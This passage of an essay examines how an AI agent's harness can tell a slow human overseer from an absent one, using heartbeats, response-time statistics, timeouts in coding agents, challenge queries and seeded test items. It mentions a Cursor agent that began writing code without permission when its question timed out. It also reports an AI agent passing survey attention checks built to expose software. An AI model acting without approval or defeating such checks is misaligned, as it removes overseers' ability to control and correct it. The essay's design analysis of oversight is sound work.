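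In the recordings with the lightest load, half the gaps between heartbeats were under about 10 milliseconds and 99.9% were under 68 milliseconds, but one lasted 219.7 seconds. That gap counted as a single false alarm, so it barely affected the mistake rate, but it accounted for most of the time during which detectors were wrong. It was about 0.085% of the total recording time, which was 24 hours on each of three machines, and the lowest error on query accuracy for those recordings was about 0.1%. A designer who looked only at the typical gap, or only at the number of false alarms, would have missed it. Such outliers are especially relevant to monitoring people, whose silences vary far more than a computer's.

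The benchmark covers four machines on one network, and its time limits are thousands of times shorter than an engineer's. Its ranking of detectors is therefore weak evidence of which would work best for an overseer. The method Wang and colleagues use to select a configuration is more useful. They fix the longest acceptable detection time, discard every slower configuration, and choose from the rest the one with the fewest errors of the kind that matters. A designer could do the same with a few weeks of heartbeats from the engineer's laptop.

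### When the fault is on the agent's side

All these calculations assume that a late heartbeat reached the harness late, but it may have arrived on time when the harness was too busy to read it.

*Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) describes this problem in SWIM, a protocol that lets machines in a group check on each other. In SWIM, a machine sends a short query to another and waits for an acknowledgement. If none comes, it asks several other machines to try. If they get no answer either, it tells the group that the machine may have failed, and that machine has some time to deny it. An overloaded machine reads acknowledgements and denials late, so it reports healthy machines as failed. In a test with 100 machines, overloading four led to hundreds of false reports in which both the machine that made the report and the machine reported as failed were healthy.

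Lifeguard, an extension of SWIM, makes each machine keep a score of its own health, from 0 to 8. The score goes up by one when a query fails or when the machine has to deny a suspicion about itself, and down by one when a query succeeds. The time allowed for an acknowledgement is

500 milliseconds × (score + 1)

so a machine with a score of 3 waits two seconds and one with the maximum score waits 4.5 seconds. Lifeguard also has the helpers report back when they can't reach the target. If a machine doesn't receive even these reports, the trouble is probably at its own end, and its score rises again.

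Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 copies of the software and paused the messages of some of them for set periods. Across all the runs, false reports fell from 339,002 with plain SWIM to 5,193 with Lifeguard. The median time to detect a real pause rose only from 12.44 to 12.45 seconds, but the slowest 0.1% of detections took at least 21.2 seconds, up from at least 19.4. They were testing their own company's product with artificial pauses, but the drop in false reports is so large that it seems safe to conclude that a detector should check itself before it reports a failure elsewhere.

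The maintenance agent's harness can run several checks before it counts a silence against the engineer:

- It can compare its own clock readings. If a loop that should run every 10 seconds last ran four minutes ago, the harness was paused, and it should read any waiting messages before it computes φ.
- It can send a test request to a dummy account through the same messaging service. If the request doesn't arrive, the service or the agent's link is at fault.
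- It can look at other heartbeats. If those from the engineer's laptop, her colleague's laptop and the office router all stopped at 02:07, the likeliest cause is the agent's own connection.
- It can ask a program on another network whether the laptop's heartbeats are still arriving there. Dobre and colleagues have their detectors exchange suspicions for this reason, so that one with a broken link can learn that the machine it suspects is still responding elsewhere.

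But the agent should use the results differently from Lifeguard. In Lifeguard, a machine with a poor score waits longer before reporting that others may have failed. If the maintenance agent finds that its own connection is down, the feedback channel has failed, because the engineer's approvals and stop orders can't get through. The harness should report a link fault at once. The check only prevents it from reporting that the engineer is absent.

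### What a heartbeat is evidence of

Even with a perfect link and a perfect fit, the detector could show only that the laptop is running, not that the engineer can answer. If she falls asleep at 23:00 beside an open laptop, the heartbeats continue all night, φ stays low, and the detector misses her absence however low its threshold is. If she shuts the laptop but keeps her phone beside her, the heartbeats stop and the detector raises a false alarm.

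The harness could instead count only heartbeats that follow a key press or a mouse movement. These stop when she falls asleep, so the detector will eventually trigger. But they also stop when she spends ten minutes reading the agent's proposal without touching anything, which is what a careful overseer should do. If she skims the proposal and starts typing in another window, the heartbeats continue, so the detector can rate a careless reviewer as more responsive than a careful one.

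A heartbeat should also travel by the same route as the approvals. In the Cursor bug described earlier, an idle connection dropped while a question was open. Heartbeats on that connection would probably have exposed the drop, but heartbeats on a different one could have continued normally.

A *delivery receipt* shows that the request reached the phone, and a *read receipt* shows that an application displayed it. A developer should check what "delivered" means in the chosen service, because some services report delivery as soon as their own server accepts the request.

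| Signal | What it is evidence of | Example of a missed detection | Example of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop heartbeat | The laptop and its link work | She sleeps beside a running laptop | She has shut the laptop and is using her phone |
| Keyboard or mouse activity | Someone is using the laptop | She is busy in another window | She is reading without typing |
| Delivery receipt | The request reached the phone | The phone is charging while she sleeps | The network loses the receipt |
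| Read receipt | An application displayed the request | She opens the request and falls asleep again | She reads a preview on the locked screen, which sends no receipt |

Together, the receipts help the agent locate the problem. If there is no delivery receipt by 02:25, the phone may be off or the outward link may have failed, and the agent should try another route. If there is a delivery receipt but no read receipt, the outward link is unlikely to be at fault, and the engineer is probably asleep, busy or ignoring her phone. If there is a read receipt from 02:11 but no answer, she was probably awake then, which makes it more likely that she is just slow to reply. Her reply may also have failed on the way back, since neither receipt tests whether an approval can reach the agent.

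A read receipt means that someone probably opened the request, but a missing one may only mean that the overseer turned receipts off. The harness should learn from past requests whether her phone normally sends them. A receipt also describes only one moment, so one from 02:11 is weak evidence that she is still awake at 03:00.

The agent also gets a delivery receipt only when it sends a request, so if it sends none overnight, receipts can't show that the channel failed at 23:00. Missing heartbeats from the laptop can show that the link is broken, but not whether the engineer is asleep.

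### The command-loss timer

Spacecraft use a heartbeat that does depend on people. A *command-loss timer* counts down on board, and any valid command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the software starts a recovery routine, such as switching to a backup receiver in case the first one has failed.

For the maintenance agent, every approval, correction or stop order that the engineer sends while signed in could reset such a timer, but a running laptop wouldn't. On a busy day, her ordinary work would reset it, so she wouldn't have to do anything extra.

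The timer's length is hard to choose. Suppose she sends her last approval at 22:30 and falls asleep at 23:00. A 12-hour timer expires at 10:30 the next morning, six and a half hours after the disk fills. To raise the alarm by 03:00, the timer must be no longer than four and a half hours. But with a timer that short, she would have to wake up on a night with no requests and send a command just to prevent a false alarm. Train drivers have to respond to vigilance devices in a similar way, but they are at work and supposed to be awake.

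A timer that resets whenever an overseer sends a command can run out while the overseer is still able to respond. By the usual account, this happened to the Voyager 2 probe in April 1978, when its controllers were busy with a fault on its twin, Voyager 1, and sent Voyager 2 no commands for about a week. The timer ran out and the probe switched to its backup receiver, although the main one was working. The backup had a fault that kept it from following changes in the frequency of signals from Earth. When the probe later switched back, the main receiver soon failed for good. The controllers had to wait about another week, until the timer ran out again and the probe returned to the backup, before they could get a command through.

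The timer had counted correctly, since no command had arrived. But the recovery routine was designed for a broken receiver, and in this case nobody had sent a command. The maintenance agent could make the same mistake if it treated a quiet week as proof that its engineer had gone. Before raising the alarm, it should check whether she had any reason to send a command. If she had none, it should send her a request that needs an answer.

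The timer also works only if a person sends the commands that reset it. If the engineer gets tired of false alarms and writes a script that sends a harmless command every four hours, the timer will never expire. It will then show only that the script is running, which the laptop's heartbeat already showed.

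## Telling a slow overseer from an absent one by response time

At 02:25 the maintenance agent's request has been open for 25 minutes, and the harness has found no fault in the link. The engineer may be about to answer, or she may be asleep. The agent can't know which before the deadline, for the same reason that a program can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. But it can estimate how likely each is if it knows how often she is absent and how often she takes this long to answer when she is present.

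### The formula for one silent request

The *prior probability* of absence, p, is the agent's estimate before it starts waiting. For the engineer, p is 5%. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that an available overseer has not replied after time t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The engineer's median response time is 10 minutes, so S(10) = 0.5.

Leaving link faults aside, a silence of length t can come about in two ways. With probability p she is absent, and then silence is certain. With probability 1 − p she is available, and then the chance of silence is S(t). Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, divides the first by the total:

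P(absent | no reply by t) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) S(t))

The same calculation can be done by counting requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the engineer is absent for 50, and none of these gets a reply. She is available for the other 950, and half of those, 475, are still unanswered after 10 minutes. She is therefore absent for 50 of the 525 requests unanswered at that point, or 9.5%. Ten minutes of silence has roughly doubled the probability that she is absent, which started at 5%.

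Beyond 10 minutes the median is no help, because many different curves pass through the same median. Here are three:

- The exponential, S(t) = 2^(−t/10), halves every 10 minutes.
- The lognormal is the curve for reply times whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. With a log standard deviation of 1.2, S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/10) ÷ 1.2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- The heavy-tailed curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10), falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

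Suppose for now that the decision isn't due for several days, so that almost any reply from an available engineer would be in time. The formula then gives these probabilities that she is absent:

| Silence so far | Exponential | Lognormal | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 minutes | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 25 minutes | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 44% | 27% |
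| 4 hours | nearly 100% | 93% | 57% |

For the first 25 minutes the choice of curve hardly matters. After an hour it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

### Why the tail decides

The 50 requests sent to an absent engineer never get a reply, so the probability of absence after a given wait depends on how quickly the other 950 are answered. After an hour, about 15 of those 950 are still unanswered under the exponential curve, 64 under the lognormal and 136 under the heavy-tailed curve. Most of the unanswered requests are therefore absences under the exponential, while under the heavy-tailed curve nearly three quarters belong to an engineer who will eventually answer.

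The curves also give different remaining waits after a long silence. If the engineer is available but has been silent for an hour, the median further wait under the exponential is 10 minutes, the same as at the start. It is about 30 minutes under the lognormal and 70 minutes under the heavy-tailed curve. If someone's response times follow the heavy-tailed curve, an hour's silence probably means they are busy with something that will take a while longer.

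To reach 90% confidence that the overseer is absent, a detector would have to wait 74 minutes, nearly three and a half hours, or more than 28 hours, depending on the curve.

Choosing the wrong curve therefore leads to predictable errors. Suppose the designer assumes an exponential curve and raises the alarm once absence is more likely than not, which takes about 42 minutes. The designer expects 50 false alarms from the 950 requests, but if the true curve is heavy-tailed, there will be about 181. If the designer assumes a heavy tail and the true curve is exponential, the alarm comes after three hours, which on the night of the full disk is an hour after the database has stopped.

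### When the decision is due soon

The disk will be full at 04:00, and a heavy tail contains many replies that would come after that. To count these late replies as absences too, let p stand only for the requests that she would never answer, and let D be the time allowed for the decision:

P(no reply by D | no reply by t) = (p + (1 − p) S(D)) ÷ (p + (1 − p) S(t))

At 03:00, with t = 60 and D = 120 minutes, this comes to 77% for the exponential, 60% for the lognormal and 66% for the heavy-tailed curve. The heavy-tailed figure was 27% when the deadline was days away. After an hour of silence, an engineer whose response times are heavy-tailed is less likely to be gone, but if she is still there, she is quite likely to reply too late.

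So the designer can judge whether an approval will arrive by 04:00 even while fairly unsure of the tail. The tail matters more when the agent can move the deadline. If the agent could compress some logs to free enough disk space to last until noon, waiting would be worthwhile under the heavy-tailed curve. It would be nearly pointless under the exponential curve, where almost everyone who replies at all would have done so by 03:00.

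### How long people take to reply

The largest samples of response times come from email. Kooti, Aiello, Grbovic and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied more than two million users who exchanged 16 billion messages. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and 90% within a day. The most common reply time was about two minutes.

A day is about 31 times that median. Under the exponential, fewer than one reply in a billion would take longer than a day, compared with 0.2% under the lognormal above and 3% under the heavy-tailed curve. The actual figure in the email data was 10%. A lognormal matches both the median and that 10% if its log standard deviation is about 2.7. If the engineer's replies had that log standard deviation and a median of 10 minutes, the chance that she was absent would be only 17% after an hour of silence and 31% after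 four hours.

That is probably too pessimistic for one person on call. The email figures pool millions of people, which makes the tail longer. If one person always answers within five minutes and another always takes a day, each is easy to predict, but a curve fitted to both has a long tail. Someone on call has also agreed to answer quickly, unlike someone who receives an ordinary email.

*Pauses and Response Latencies* (Kalman, Ravid, Raban and Rafaeli, 2006) compared response times in employees' emails at the energy company Enron, university course discussion groups, and a service where people paid for answers to questions. Of more than 150,000 responses, at least 70% came within their group's average response time, and at most 4% took longer than ten times the average. An exponential distribution would put 63% within the average, which is too low, and fewer than one in 20,000 beyond ten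 times the average. A lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1.2 is consistent with both limits, with 73% within the average and 0.6% beyond ten times the average.

Even waiting ten times the average response time may not be enough to conclude that an overseer is absent. If 4% of an available overseer's replies take longer than that, and the prior probability of absence, p, is 5%, the probability of absence at that point is only 57%.

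Researchers disagree about the exact form of the tail. Barabási (2005), in *The Origin of Bursts and Heavy Tails in Human Dynamics*, argued that email reply times follow a power law, in which very long waits are far more common than an exponential allows. He attributed this to people dealing with the most urgent item first, so that most items get quick attention while a few wait a long time. Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2006), in *Log-normal Statistics in E-mail Communication Patterns*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal fitted better. A designer can leave this dispute open, since both sides reject the exponential. Barabási's explanation also implies that the agent's request may be waiting behind other work. An engineer repairing a failed payment system at 02:25 may well leave a question about backups until later, even though she is awake.

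There is much less public evidence on how long people take to reply to agents, and much of it is complaints from users whom a timer cut off. In the Cursor forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, one user describes brainstorming sessions in which the agent asked up to ten questions at once, and answering them sometimes took significant thought and manual investigation. Another user had put the questions off until later. We can't calculate a median response time from these accounts, but they suggest that some replies are quick choices and others require long work, a mixture that produces a heavy tail.

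### Estimating the curve from the log

With a long enough log, the designer doesn't need a curve. They can take every past request that was still unanswered after an hour and count how many stayed unanswered until the decision was due. In the heavy-tailed case with a distant deadline, 186 of the 1,000 logged requests were still unanswered after an hour, and 50 of those were never answered. The estimate is 50 ÷ 186, or 27%, which matches the formula.

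A curve becomes necessary when there are too few long silences to count. Fitting one goes wrong most often over the requests that nobody answered, because the log doesn't label them as absences. If the designer plots the share of *all* requests still open at each time, the result is not S(t) but

p + (1 − p) S(t)

which levels off at p. Using this curve in place of S(t) counts the absences twice. Under the exponential, the probability of absence after an hour would then come out at 45% instead of 77%, and the alarm would be late. Reading p off the curve too early is also a mistake. After four hours of a heavy tail, 88 of the 1,000 requests are still open, which suggests a p of 8.8% when the truth is 5%.

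Other requests end before the engineer replies, perhaps because a colleague answered first or the agent withdrew the question. Statisticians call these observations *censored*. The agent knows only that her reply would have taken longer than the agent waited.

Suppose the log holds eight requests from shifts when she was certainly at work. She answered five, after 4, 7, 10, 18 and 50 minutes. A colleague answered the other three, after 15, 30 and 30 minutes. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a method from medical statistics, goes through her replies in order. At each one it multiplies the running total by the share of requests still open that remained open afterwards:

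S(40) = 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.47

The last factor is 3/4 because only four requests were still open at 18 minutes: three had been answered by her and one by the colleague. Two shortcuts give much lower figures:

| Treatment of the three censored requests | S(40) | P(absent) after 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.47 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 0.20 | 21% |
| Count them as her own replies | 0.125 | 30% |

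Both shortcuts make the engineer look faster than she is, so both lead to false alarms. Eight requests are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Kaplan–Meier assumes that whether the colleague stepped in was unrelated to how long she would have taken to answer. If he tends to take over the hard questions, Kaplan–Meier will also make her look too fast.

If every question times out after 60 seconds, the agent's log can't contain a reply that took 90, and no statistical method can recover the distribution of response times beyond that cutoff. The harness should therefore keep accepting and recording late replies, even when they can no longer change the decision. It could also leave some harmless questions open for a day to measure how long the slowest replies take.

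In Anthropic's toolkit for building applications on Claude, permission requests and clarifying questions both call a function that the developer writes, and the agent pauses until that function returns a response. The developer can easily record response times in that function.

### Time of day, difficulty and announced absence

Using one curve and one p for all requests will give the wrong estimate for nearly every individual request. Suppose that 800 of the engineer's 1,000 requests come during working hours, when she misses 8, and 200 come at night, when she misses 42. Then p is still 5% overall, but it is 1% by day and 21% at night. With the lognormal curve, an hour of silence means a 13% chance of absence by day and an 80% chance at night. A detector that uses the pooled figure of 44% will therefore interrupt people needlessly by day and react too late at night.

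Her replies are probably slower at night as well. If her median reply time after midnight rises to 20 minutes, the night figure drops from 80% to 60%. Weekdays and weekends also need separate medians.

People's responsiveness depends on circumstances that software can record. Kooti and colleagues found a median reply time of 28 minutes on phones and 62 minutes on desktop computers. In *Responsiveness in Instant Messaging*, Avrahami and Hudson (2006) recorded over 90,000 messages from 16 volunteers. They built models to predict whether a message that opened a conversation would get a reply within a set limit, from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. The best predictions were right 90.1% of the time. The sample was small, though, and high accuracy is easier to reach when most messages have the same outcome.

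The estimate should also account for how difficult the request is. An engineer can approve a restart in a few seconds but may need 40 minutes to check whether three weeks of backups are the only copies. If the detector uses one response-time curve for both, it will raise most of its false alarms while the engineer is doing careful work. The harness can sort requests by information available before it sends them, such as the kind of action, the length of the proposal and the number of questions. Replies that come too fast for the difficulty are a separate warning sign, which the section on inattention covers.

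When the overseer says she is leaving, the agent can infer her absence without waiting. One user who replied to Thariq, the Claude Code developer, tells the agent when dinner is about to start and gives it work for the next two hours, and reports that this succeeds fairly often. For those two hours p might be 95%, so the probability of absence is 95% as soon as a question is sent. It shouldn't be 100%, because people come back early or glance at their phones. After two hours p should fall again, though not all the way, since dinners overrun. If the detector never clears the announcement, it will report an absence long after she has returned.

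Evidence can also lower p. If she approved a different request three minutes ago, p should be well below its usual value for that hour.

### A new overseer

Splitting the log by hour, weekday and difficulty leaves few requests in each group, and a new overseer starts with none. Suppose a second engineer joins and answers her first ten requests, the slowest in 25 minutes. Taken literally, her record gives p = 0. The formula then returns zero whenever S is above zero, so the detector would never report an absence. The record also gives S(26) = 0, as if she always replied within 26 minutes, so at 26 minutes the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

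The usual remedy is to start from colleagues' records and let her own gradually take over. The designer might treat the team's experience as equivalent to 40 requests, 2 of them absences. After her first ten, p is

(2 + 0) ÷ (40 + 10) = 4%

The same weights work for the curve. If the team's S(30) is 0.18, as it is for the lognormal, hers is

(40 × 0.18 + 10 × 0) ÷ 50 = 0.144

After 30 minutes of silence, there is then a 22% probability that the overseer is absent. Once she has 400 requests of her own, the team's record makes up only a tenth of each estimate.

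The weight of 40 is a judgement. If it is too small, one unlucky night can push p up sharply. If it is too large, an unusually slow engineer will set off false alarms for months before the detector adapts. How much the existing engineers differ is a sensible guide to choosing the weight. If they all reply alike, the team's record deserves a lot of weight.

### Sixty seconds in Claude Code

A fixed timeout accounts for none of this because it applies the same waiting time to every person and question, as the Claude Code timer described earlier did.

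Anthropic seems to have added the timer in version 2.1.198, on 1 July 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an outside examination of the released files, lists new settings for "AFK" (away from keyboard) countdowns and timeouts. Anthropic's official release notes, *v2.1.198*, describe dozens of changes but do not mention either one. Anthropic made the timeout optional in version 2.1.200.

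Thariq had wanted to keep unanswered questions from blocking long jobs. He wrote that feedback inside the company had been good, and that the change should have been optional and listed in the changelog from the start. Users objected that a minute is too short to give an informed answer. One was checking the product documentation on a second monitor when the program moved on without his answer. He wrote that he could barely read the context for a question in 60 seconds.

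Under the formula, both sides could be right about their own work. As a made-up example, suppose that people at the keyboard answer simple questions in a median of 20 seconds, with a lognormal tail like the engineer's, so that 18% of their answers take more than 60 seconds. If a user works alongside the agent and is absent for 5% of questions, a minute of silence means a 23% chance that the user is absent. If a user starts a long job and is away for half of the questions, the chance is 85%. The people who tested the timer inside Anthropic may have been mostly the second kind of user. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders are less well equipped than Anthropic's staff for long unsupervised runs.

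A one-minute timeout is weaker evidence of absence when the question is harder. If the user has to read documentation to answer and the median response time is three minutes, 82% of available users will still be silent after one minute, and the probability of absence for the user at the keyboard rises only from 5% to 6%.

According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), when the countdown ends, the program takes whichever option is selected at that moment, or none, regardless of which is marked "Recommended". This makes such false alarms worse, because a user who has moved the selection to an option just to think about it may find that the program has chosen it.

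The current setting lets each user choose a timeout, but the same one applies to all questions. Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that it works only in a user's personal settings and that the program ignores it in a project's files. A team therefore can't give a risky project a longer limit than a harmless one. Tsukuboshi recommends ten minutes for long unattended work, and no timeout where important decisions are likely. One commenter in the discussion with Thariq wanted separate timeout policies for questions about authorisation, missing information and preferences.

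In November 2026, Anthropic added an option that sets the waiting time for permission prompts to zero. With it on, the program denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a person, and the agent continues the rest of its turn. This treats the overseer as always absent, which is safe as far as the blocked action is concerned. But the log should record these denials as automatic, or they will look like very fast replies from the overseer.

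### Timers in Cursor and Codex

Cursor's users ran into the same problem. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member acknowledged that nobody could extend the timer or turn it off, and said Cursor had chosen the default to suit most people. A timeout that suits most people can still be wrong for most of the difficult questions. In another thread, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, the agent was supposed to be only planning, but it began writing code without permission when its question timed out. Staff called this a known issue and said the best workaround was to answer before the timeout.

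Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar timer with a different way of setting it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for the interface between Codex and the applications that display it, lists an experimental function that puts one to three short questions to the user. The timer is an optional field on such a question, as Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, describes it, citing OpenAI's documentation. If the field contains a number of milliseconds, the application may settle the question by itself after that time. (Mercer is a pen name used by a company that sells connections between agents and other services.)

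The language model fills in this field when it asks the question. This could work better than a fixed limit because the model can allow more time for harder questions, but models judge durations poorly, and this one has no record of the user's reply times. Mercer reports that some users stopped the countdown by telling the model to leave the field out, but others found that it could still appear. A small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the application is more reliable. As of 31 July 2026, users' request for a simple off switch was still open in OpenAI's issue tracker.

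OpenClaw, another agent program, does not let the model decide how long to wait for approval. The approval window is ten minutes, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, nothing the model writes can override the time budget. The engineer's median response time is also ten minutes, so half of her replies would come too late.

By September 2026 OpenAI was testing a design that uses more of the evidence about whether the user is present. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), an independent blog post based on the published code changes, describes test versions in which the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer. A new question appears with a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. As of 5 September these changes had not reached a stable release.

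Waiting holds up less work if the agent can continue with other tasks, so the timer can be longer. Clearing the countdown when the user opens a question also avoids the complaint that Claude Code's users made, since opening it is good evidence that someone is there. But this doesn't help a user who reads documentation in another window before opening the question. It can also miss an absence, because no countdown remains if the user opens the question and is then called away. To catch that, a detector would need to start a second clock when the question is opened and compare it with the user's past decision times.

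## Challenge queries that ask the overseer to show they are present

A *challenge query* is a message sent to test whether the overseer is present and paying attention. Like a heartbeat, it can go out before any decision is needed. If the harness sends one at 23:00 and the engineer hasn't answered after an hour, four hours remain to find someone else before the disk fills.

A challenge can also help distinguish a slow overseer from an absent one, because tapping a button takes much less time than checking three weeks of backups. Under the lognormal curve, the probability of absence after 25 minutes of silence was 19%. Suppose the harness now sends a message with a button marked "I'm looking at it", and an available engineer taps it within five minutes 90% of the time. If she doesn't tap it, the probability of absence rises to about 70%. But an engineer who missed the first notification will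 probably miss the second. If half of the available engineers who are still silent miss both, the probability rises only to 30%.

Challenge queries differ in how much a correct answer proves:

| Query | A correct answer is evidence that | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed detection | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Someone or something responded | She is driving and can't touch her phone | She taps by reflex | Seconds, plus the interruption |
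| Question about the request | The text was read | She makes a typing error | She copies a number without thinking | Up to a few minutes |
| Seeded item | She judged a request correctly | She is attentive but overlooks the fault | She recognises the test | As much as a real request |
| Authenticated reply | Her key or fingerprint was used | Her phone battery is flat | She approves without reading | Seconds |

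### Pressing a button

Railways have long used the simplest kind of query. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines an *alerter* as a device that monitors some of the driver's control movements. If the driver makes none for a set time, the alerter uses lights and sounds to prompt a response. If the driver still doesn't move a control or press the reset, the brakes stop the train.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the time before the warning as

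interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

with a tolerance of 10 seconds. Below 20 mph the interval is about two minutes. At 60 mph it is 40 seconds and at 30 mph it is 80 seconds, and in both cases the train travels two thirds of a mile. The maintenance agent could follow the same principle and set the interval between challenges by how much damage it could do in that time.

Designers have tried several ways to reset an alerter. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990) describes a pedal that restricted where the driver could sit, a button that gave the driver an extra task, and a touch sensor that a driver could defeat by rigging an electrical connection to the seat. The newer device tested in the paper counted ordinary use of the throttle, brakes and horn, so a busy driver got fewer prompts. However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB),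 which investigates US transport accidents, found that inputs can reset an alerter without showing that the crew is still engaged, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

On 28 June 2004, a freight train near Macdona, Texas, passed a stop signal at 45 mph and hit another train. Chlorine from a punctured tank car killed the conductor and two residents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Over the Long Haul, Fatigue Kills*, nobody had touched the brakes. The NTSB (2006) concluded that fatigue had kept the crew from responding properly to the signals.

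The locomotive had an alerter, which worked when investigators tested it afterwards. In the last three and a half miles, the train passed two signals warning of the stop ahead. At 45 mph, that distance takes over four minutes, and the alerter's interval is 53 seconds. The engineer therefore almost certainly reset it several times, by moving a control or pressing the button, without acting on the signals.

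In Italy, Pasquini, Rizzo and Save studied a train driver who acknowledged a warning and still missed a stop signal. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) recounts that many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button, ready to silence the warning, and many pressed it without looking at the display. The system's warnings were often uninformative or inaccurate, which probably encouraged the habit.

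Ozdemir and colleagues looked for the same habit in a US simulator and didn't find it. Nine engineers took part for up to six hours each, and the analysis covered eight of them. This is weak evidence that engineers don't develop such a reflex over years of work, especially since two participants said the unfamiliar surroundings had made them more attentive than usual.

The simulator test is more informative about false alarms. The researchers also asked the engineers to press a button when they heard certain unfamiliar tones. The engineers failed to respond to nine of the 68 tones (13%) within the 15 seconds allowed, even though they were driving at the time. A detector that treated one missed prompt as proof of absence would have wrongly reported an engineer absent all nine times.

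In *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) presumed that a driver could operate the German device properly without sustained attention, because it sends obvious signals at a regular pace. This is a reason to expect missed detections from such devices. The patent *Locomotive personal alert system* claims that experienced operators can reset a conventional device while dozing, but this is part of an inventor's argument for an alternative, not a measurement. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since studied systems that monitor the driver's state directly.

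For the maintenance agent, a tap tests the whole route to the engineer and back, which a laptop heartbeat doesn't, but it is almost no evidence of whether she would notice that the backups are the only copies.

### Asking about the request

A harder query asks for a detail that the overseer can find only in the request. Before accepting an approval, the harness could ask, "How many days of backups will this delete?" and check that the answer is 21. A typed answer is better than multiple choice, because an engineer who taps at random among four options would pass a quarter of the time.

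She can also copy 21 from the first line without considering the consequences. Answering "Where is the other copy of these backups?" requires more thought, but ordinary code can't check the answer as easily. A correct answer in unexpected words may cause a false alarm. The question also draws her attention to the main risk, which may improve her decision but makes her answer poor evidence of how carefully she reads other requests.

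*Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) examined a similar change in train cabs. It compared a conventional alerter with a simple mental task over sessions of four or eight hours, by day and by night. The first phase had only four university students, too few to establish which works better for drivers.

Online surveys use questions of this kind on a much larger scale. An *attention check* might tell the participant to choose "strongly disagree", to catch anyone who clicks without reading. This assumes that a person is answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to answer surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of such checks, which included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose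 software.

An engineer could likewise let an assistant program answer her messages. Suppose there is a 5% chance that software is answering, and that people pass a content question 95% of the time. After a correct answer, the chance that software gave it is

0.05 × 0.998 ÷ (0.05 × 0.998 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 5.2%

The correct answer has made software slightly more likely, because software makes fewer mistakes.

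Researchers disagree about how often this happens in surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and conflate different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers an analysis that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Both works have authors with ties to Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants and so has an interest in the answer. However, Natalia Pinzón, a researcher not involved in the analysis, called it rigorous, but warned that people also submit fraudulent answers, sometimes with the help of language models.

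There is older evidence that apparent bots can be people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes finding that answers that looked automated came from paid survey-takers abroad with poor English.

The dispute is about how common automated answers are. Westwood's result shows that software can answer correctly, so a correct answer can't rule software out. Survey data can't settle the separate question of how often engineers delegate their approvals.

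### Seeding requests with a known answer

A *seeded item* looks like an ordinary request, but the tester knows the right answer beforehand. For the maintenance agent, it might be a proposal to delete some backups because a second copy exists, with an attached file list showing that the second copy is empty. An engineer who checks the list should reject the proposal.

Airport security has used seeded items for decades. *Threat image projection*, or TIP, adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When US airports were about to introduce it, officials hoped it would make staff more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

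*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes the procedure at a European airport. The software added a fictional threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the software immediately reported whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

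The researchers analysed about 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 screeners over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Their hit rate for fictional items was higher, and it rose from below 90% to about 90% over the four years. Screeners whose hit rate for fictional items was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

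So the fictional items measured a real skill but overstated it, probably in part because some of them looked fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at an angle among neatly packed belongings. Screeners in the research considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Seeded approval requests could have similar giveaways, such as a server name that nobody recognises. An engineer who learns to spot these will pass every test but may still approve a real mistake.

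Buser and colleagues also measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. About 100 fictional items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Their data fitted the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the effect of making a test k times as long:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

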